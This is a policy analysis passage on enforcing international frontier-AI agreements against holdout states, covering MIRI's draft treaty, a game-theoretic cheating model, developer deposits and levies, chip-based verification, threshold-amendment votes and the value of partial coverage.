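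### Forcing a country that never agreed

A treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it, yet MIRI's draft would allow members to use force against such a state. An outsider may also see the arrangement as a way for two powers to keep everyone else behind, and the draft does little to address that concern. The council alone could amend the agreement, and other members could only make suggestions. Inspecting a suspicious site would require the council's consensus, so with only two countries on the council, either could block an inspection of its own territory, though each would run independent checks on the other.

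Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so stopping it would be self-defence. They also point out that states already act against foreign weapons programmes without such an agreement. Their text would at least require states to explain an operation publicly, limit its target and stop once the danger had passed. Clear rules might also deter a project before anyone used force.

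Those are improvements on having no rules, but the argument from self-defence persuades only people who accept the danger. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away, or controllable, would see an attack on its data centres as aggression. Only members would have promised not to treat such operations as provocations, and an outsider might have nuclear weapons. The threat of attack could also cause the race it is meant to prevent, because a state might rush to finish before others could stop it, as MIRI itself recognises.

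Trade restrictions are easier to defend, because each member decides only what crosses its own border. They can still be unfair if a few rich countries write the standard. Trager and colleagues would put countries with and without frontier developers on the governing board, along with independent experts. They also warn that powerful states may refuse to take part without extra influence, such as weighted votes or reserved seats. More votes for the United States and China might persuade them to join, but would make the rules look less legitimate to countries like Kenya. A coalition that depends on chips would probably still find it harder to do without the United States than without those countries.

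### Rival blocs and rewards for waiting

Excluded countries can also work together. China has founded its own AI organisation with 28 other countries, and American chip controls have given it a reason to develop its own chip suppliers. If an agreement left China out, it could offer chips and models to other holdouts. These chips and models would be worse than American ones at first, but perhaps good enough to make the coalition's penalty bearable.

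MIRI and LawAI avoid this problem with China by putting it in the first group, but they risk creating the same problem for others. Europeans who already worry about depending on the United States would have to depend on China too. The bridge powers plan is partly a response to such fears. Certification addresses them better because any country that meets the standard can join, but it works only if the organisation judges countries by their rules rather than their alliances.

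Even if membership brings benefits, a small country might sensibly wait to join. MIRI expects the founders to set up most of the monitoring, which would make joining cheaper for small countries later. Suppose that access to shared computing power is worth 2 units a year to a small country, while monitoring costs it 3 units a year for the agreement's first two years and 1 a year after that. If it joined at once, it would lose 1 unit in each of those two years, so it would do better to join in the third. If the founders paid half of its costs in the first two years, it would gain 0.5 units a year from the start and have no reason to delay.

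It is therefore better to give early joiners the most help than to promise every country the same help whenever it joins. A ban on chip sales to non-members also penalizes waiting from the first day, at least for countries that need chips. A coalition might still prefer to pay a latecomer that had 50,000 chips, but the next country with a large stock would see this and ask for more.

### What the first to cheat would gain

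The last objection is that no agreement can survive if a few months of secret work would bring victory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of chips with built-in controls, tested this with a simple model of two rival blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth *W*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the first cheater's chance of winning a race that does not, a bloc gains nothing by cheating as long as:

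*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest a *W* of 1.5 and a risk of catastrophe (*d*) of 10%. At those values, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has at least a 74% chance of winning. If *W* is 2, a 56% chance is enough. With a high enough risk of catastrophe, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a cheater who is certain to win. By the paper's own inequality, that threshold is 1 − 1/*W*, or one in three when *W* is 1.5, although the paper gives it as 1/*W*.

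They then compare two kinds of agreement. In the first, devices on the chips let each side check what the other is doing but do not prevent anything. A cheater is soon caught and its rival can respond at once, so the cheater's chance of winning stays close to even. If that chance is 55%, cheating is worth 0.74, less than the 1 the cheater already has. In the second, the chips block forbidden work, and nobody can change the rules alone. However, a bloc that secretly found a way round the lock could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. If that raised its chance of winning to 80%, cheating would be worth 1.08, more than the 1 it already has.

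Aarne and Petrie conclude that the agreement based on checking would probably be more stable, except where a few hours of forbidden work could be decisive, because no response would be fast enough. They thought this case implausible in 2025. Checking also leaves both sides with many unlocked chips, so if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed could be very fast.

The same calculation applies to a leading country deciding whether to join. A country with an 80% chance of winning would stay out if it put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, because racing would be worth 1.08, but would join if it put the risk at 20%, because racing would then be worth 0.96. Evidence about the danger might therefore do more than a moderate penalty to bring in a leading holdout. The country behind could also offer concessions to make joining worth more.

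The model makes agreement look somewhat easier than it is. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3, cheating would become worthwhile at a 68% chance of winning instead of 74%. The model also has only two players. A third country that had not signed could race without cheating, and the two members would have to decide whether to stop it, pay it or resume racing.

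## Would the older devices work on a frontier AI holdout?

Nobody has yet tried any of these draft AI agreements on a real holdout. The older devices that governments and creditors used each worked because of conditions that frontier AI may not share.

### Deposits and payment cuts

The tobacco settlement needed a stream of payments that could be reduced, a unit to count, and courts. US states still have the courts, but no group of governments receives a yearly payment from AI developers. Coalition members would have to create one before they could threaten to cut it. The states suing OpenAI could do so by settling for payments spread over many years, and a coalition of countries could put a small levy on AI sales.

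Frontier AI activity is harder to count than cigarettes, which carry a tax stamp. The usual legal measure is the number of training operations, but developers report that number themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check it. Chips are easier to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though knowing who owns a chip is not enough to establish where it is or how it is being used. Revenue is the easiest to count because tax authorities already do it, but a deposit based on revenue would miss a developer that gives its models away or uses them only internally.

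A deposit also needs a legal claim behind it. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) offers US states a model bill that would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, even if they had been careful. It would apply to developers anywhere if the harm reached the state or people there could use the model. The bill requires no deposit or insurance, so a state might win a judgment against a foreign company and have nothing to collect, which is the problem the escrow statutes addressed. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and that this will lead to conflicts over who pays.

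Smokers' medical bills rise roughly in line with cigarette sales, so a fixed deposit per pack made sense. But an AI disaster could cost far more than the developer had ever earned. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and probably no single AI firm could pay for a disaster of that size, according to an article in Lawfare. Insurers would not currently cover the gap. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), they protect themselves against widespread AI failures by excluding some of them and capping policies in the tens of millions of dollars.

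Even a large deposit might not make a developer more careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimated from mid-2025 finances that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20 billion judgment but many AI start-ups could not. Yet Trout, who works for an AI insurer, doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold that much in cash, because they believe they are racing to decide humanity's future. A deposit could still affect where a company trains its models or whether it accepts an audit, since those are closer to ordinary business decisions about cost.

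Trout would instead require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion in insurance against catastrophes, and would not let any of them use an insurer of its own. He expects commercial insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million, so he wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned jointly by its customers. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) argues that a mutual would enforce standards and review its members' incidents because the members' own money would be at stake. Developers would have a reason to police one another, but only those within reach of the law would have to join.

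### Binding votes, joint settlements and trade bans

Bond clauses work because creditors agree in advance to be bound by a vote, and a court will enforce the result. A government outside an AI agreement has not consented to its rules, but companies in its territory might. A chip seller could make each buyer promise to follow safety rules that a majority of the coalition adopts later, and sue any buyer that broke the promise. The clause would cover only new sales, so it would spread slowly, and a court would struggle to enforce it against a foreign government's own laboratory.

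Chips could do part of the court's work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a tamper-resistant processor that would block forbidden computations on a chip, under rules that governments could update with digital signatures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites estimates that mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread.

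Meta and the opioid distributors put more money into their settlements when more governments signed, because they wanted to end lawsuits everywhere. OpenAI may come to want the same. But a country that refuses AI rules has no lawsuits to settle, so the closest equivalent for countries would be a single approval that lets a developer sell in every member's market. A company facing ten separate reviews might accept one strict review instead, whatever its home government thought.

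Trade bans worked where outsiders could not replace the goods that members withheld. Almost no country can replace advanced chips today, but any country can replace a finished model by downloading an open-weight one.

These devices put pressure on companies more easily than on governments. An agreement that combined them would have to turn that pressure into a reason for the companies' governments to act.

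### An illustration with ten members

Suppose ten jurisdictions, whose customers spend $40 billion a year on frontier AI, make an agreement with four terms. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. A jurisdiction passes a matching-law test if it makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours and admit an independent auditor every year. It must enforce these duties, but it does not have to join.
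2. A developer that has its headquarters or trains a frontier model in a jurisdiction that fails the test must deposit 5% of its sales to members' customers each year. It receives the interest as it accrues and gets the deposit back after ten years, unless someone wins a claim against it.
3. A 1% levy on frontier AI sales in the ten markets raises $400 million a year for shared computing and safety testing, worth $40 million to each member. A member that does not enforce the rules loses three-quarters of its share for that year.
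4. Seven of the ten members can change the technical thresholds, such as the number of training operations that brings a model under the rules. Changes take effect after 60 days.

The test would build on existing law. CSIS found four measures for frontier developers that recur in American and foreign legislation. But small differences between laws could matter a lot. Of the three US states' frontier laws, only Illinois's would pass as written, because the other two don't require a yearly audit. A coalition would probably have to accept equivalent rules, and then argue about what counts as equivalent.

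The levy provides the missing stream of money. If enforcement costs a member $10 million a year, a member that neglects it saves that amount but loses $30 million if caught. When inspectors catch half of negligent members, the average loss is $15 million, which exceeds the saving. If they catch only a quarter, the average loss falls to $7.5 million and neglecting enforcement becomes profitable.

Three jurisdictions outside the agreement fail the test. The table shows what the deposits would cost their developers if they borrow at 10% and earn 4% on the deposit, as in the cigarette example. At those rates, each $100 deposited for ten years costs about $37 in today's money.

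| | Small host of a data centre | Rich chip importer | Leading AI power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' yearly sales to members | $2 billion | $500 million | $30 billion |
| Yearly deposits | $100 million | $25 million | $1.5 billion |
| Cost of making those deposits | $37 million | $9 million | $553 million |
| Yearly cost of following the rules | $20 million | $20 million | $100 million |

### The small host

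A foreign developer trains its models in the small jurisdiction to avoid audits. This saves it $20 million a year, but the deposits cost it $37 million, so it would rather accept the rules. It will either move or ask its host to pass a matching law. If the data centre brings the host $15 million a year in taxes and fees, and a regulator costs $3 million, the host should pass the law. Low-tax islands made a similar calculation when they introduced their own top-up taxes.

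The deposit stops working if the developer's sales to members are below about $1.1 billion, because making the deposits is then cheaper than following the rules. A developer with no sales to members owes no deposit.

The host could also pass the law and ignore it, so the coalition would have to find and inspect the data centre. Small sites are hard to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, but one with 1,000 can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. They cite a test in which software that looks for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They say that if a government hides its chips, nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

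### The rich country that imports its chips

This country's developer sells mainly at home. The developer would rather pay $9 million for the deposits than $20 million to follow the rules, and $40 million of shared benefits means little to a rich government. The agreement therefore fails unless members control something else the country needs.

Advanced chips could be that thing. Suppose members sold them only to jurisdictions with matching laws, and new chips were worth $1 billion a year to the holdout. The holdout would then have a strong reason to pass the law, unless a supplier outside the coalition was willing to sell to it. Even if it were cut off from new chips, it would keep the ones it already had.

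Whether the country agrees may depend on what the coalition asks it to accept. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that many states would find it unacceptable for foreigners to be able to switch off their chips remotely. A law that the country's own regulator enforces, with visits from foreign inspectors, would be a smaller concession and needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that secure on-chip checks are at least two years away, but explains that inspections and a chip registry could track the chips in the meantime if governments had the political will. In this case, the country's need for chips could create that political will.

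### The leading AI power

The deposit looks most effective against the leading power, whose five developers would pay $553 million to avoid rules that cost $100 million, so they would have good reason to ask their government for a matching law.

But they also supply three-quarters of the members' market, so they could make members' own customers pay for the deposits by raising prices about 1.8%. Cigarette makers outside the tobacco settlement were much less able to do this, because the companies that signed had started with more than 99% of the market. A coalition that relies on a holdout's products is in a much weaker position.

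The leading power's government could also retaliate. If it threatened tariffs that would cost members $10 billion a year, they would keep the rule only if they valued it at more than that. The deposits would not help cover the loss, since members must return them unless someone wins a claim. The minimum tax offered its members revenue they could keep, and they still gave in to the United States.

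Members could instead exempt any company that accepts audits, even if its government does not. Some companies might agree, since OpenAI and Anthropic have signed safety texts that the US government has not. This could preserve much of the rule for commercial products, but it would not cover a company that refused or a secret military project.

The older devices mostly dealt with small holdouts, such as minor cigarette makers and Hamilton. The United States, by contrast, has most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. A coalition can manage without a small cigarette maker, but if the United States held out, the coalition would have to negotiate with it or accept having no control over much of frontier development.

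### Changing the thresholds by vote

A fixed compute threshold soon goes out of date as algorithms improve. If the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Amending a treaty could easily take that long if every member has to ratify the change.

Some treaties let a majority change technical details. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten limits by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The new limits normally bind all members six months after formal notice. In 2007, members used this procedure to move up the phase-out of one group of chemicals by ten years. In practice, members have decided such changes by consensus, but the possibility of a vote weakens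 any single objector.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a simplified procedure for changing its lists. After a Novichok nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in England in March 2018, members agreed in November 2019 to add that family of chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. At the rate above, the operations needed for a given AI ability would have fallen by more than 90% over those 27 months. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, is faster. Two-thirds of the members voting can protect a species, usually within 90 days of the meeting, but any member can opt out. A similar rule for AI would fail its purpose if the countries with leading developers opted out.

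Governments may also disagree about whether to raise or lower a threshold. The European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold without a new law, and some researchers have advised raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposed agreements that prohibit training above a fixed limit, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

In the ten-member agreement, any four members can block a change, but no single member has a veto. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on one. Without it, other countries could vote for a rule that slowed a chip or model used mainly by one country, or could use their votes to make that country share its technology. A country might accept that risk, as bond investors do, if it did not know whether it would be in the minority, but a leading AI power already knows it has the most to lose.

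The drawback of a veto is that it lets the member most willing to take risks set the limit for everyone. The Montreal Protocol's double majority does not avoid this if the coalition has only two leading powers, since a majority of two is both of them. Weighting votes by computing power would give a veto to the United States but not to China, which China would be unlikely to accept.

To limit the damage from deadlock, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules on the chips expire after perhaps three months. A majority could extend the rules even if the members could not all agree on new ones, so no single government could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Smaller countries could share one vote as a bloc. A coalition could also let seven members tighten a threshold for 90 days and require the leading powers' consent to make the change permanent. A leading power would then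 risk a short delay instead of an indefinite one, though 90 days is still a large part of a seven-month lead.

### Rulings that arrive too late

New Mexico's tobacco hearing came 18 years after the sales in dispute. A similar delay would make an AI ruling useless, because developers would have replaced the disputed model many times.

A coalition could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance on events that trigger a penalty. In the ten-member agreement, a refused inspection or an incident report more than 72 hours late could freeze a member's benefits while a panel decides the case. Catastrophe bonds similarly release money when a measurable event occurs, without waiting for people to prove their losses. But a badly chosen trigger can still be slow. The World Bank's pandemic bonds did not release money for Covid-19 until April 2020, after the disease had spread around the world.

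Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would also require owners to switch off hardware if the available methods cannot show that it is free of prohibited work, and inspectors would have to keep checking that it stays off. The owner then has no reason to drag out the dispute, but an honest country could lose valuable computing time because the inspectors' tools were poor.

Those tools are improving, though most tests have relied on computer operators cooperating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in such tests, but finds no systematic test against people trying to fool it. If the same 5% error rate applied to honest jobs, checking 1,000 of them would produce about 50 false alarms.

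Newer research looks at deception more directly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including when the chip was secretly training a model while supposedly serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking, but the design is still schematic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining checks on chips and other equipment with checks that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes.

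Governments would also have to agree on what the inspectors should test. Scholefield and colleagues suggest governments may need to write these standards outside the established international bodies to save time.

### What partial coverage is worth

A few cigarettes sold without a deposit add a little to the harm from smoking, but one uncontrolled AI project might be enough to cause the disaster an agreement was meant to prevent. A deposit would then only compensate the survivors. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips may remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. The owners may be using most of them for ordinary work, but a coalition cannot be sure.

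*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses the work of Milton Mueller, a sceptic who argues that governing AI through computing power would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. Start-ups have already used computers spread across continents to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Those models are well behind the frontier, but the method could make future projects harder to find.

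Aarne and Petrie reply that an agreement does not have to control every chip. Better algorithms also help the developers with the most computing power, who should therefore stay ahead of hidden projects and can use their stronger models to build defences. On this view, governments need to control the frontier as it advances but can tolerate some weaker models outside their control. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer chips, because they doubt that anyone could train a leading model across large numbers of home computers. They accept that even small amounts of computing power might eventually be dangerous.

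Partial coverage can reduce risk substantially if several projects could each cause a disaster. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 2% chance of causing one in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 18%. If an agreement halves the risk from eight of the projects and leaves the other two unrestricted, that chance falls to about 11%.

The benefit depends on what happens outside the agreement. The total returns to slightly more than 18% if the risk from each of the two unrestricted projects rises to 6%, either because researchers and customers move to them or because they skip precautions to overtake the others. A coalition can therefore gain more from covering two reckless projects than from adding several careful ones.

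Partial coverage may only delay superintelligence. If the leading developers stopped and one hidden project kept going, that project might eventually build it. The delay would still be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control such a system or governments used it to find the project. It would be much less valuable if the coalition decided its existing signatories were enough and stopped looking.
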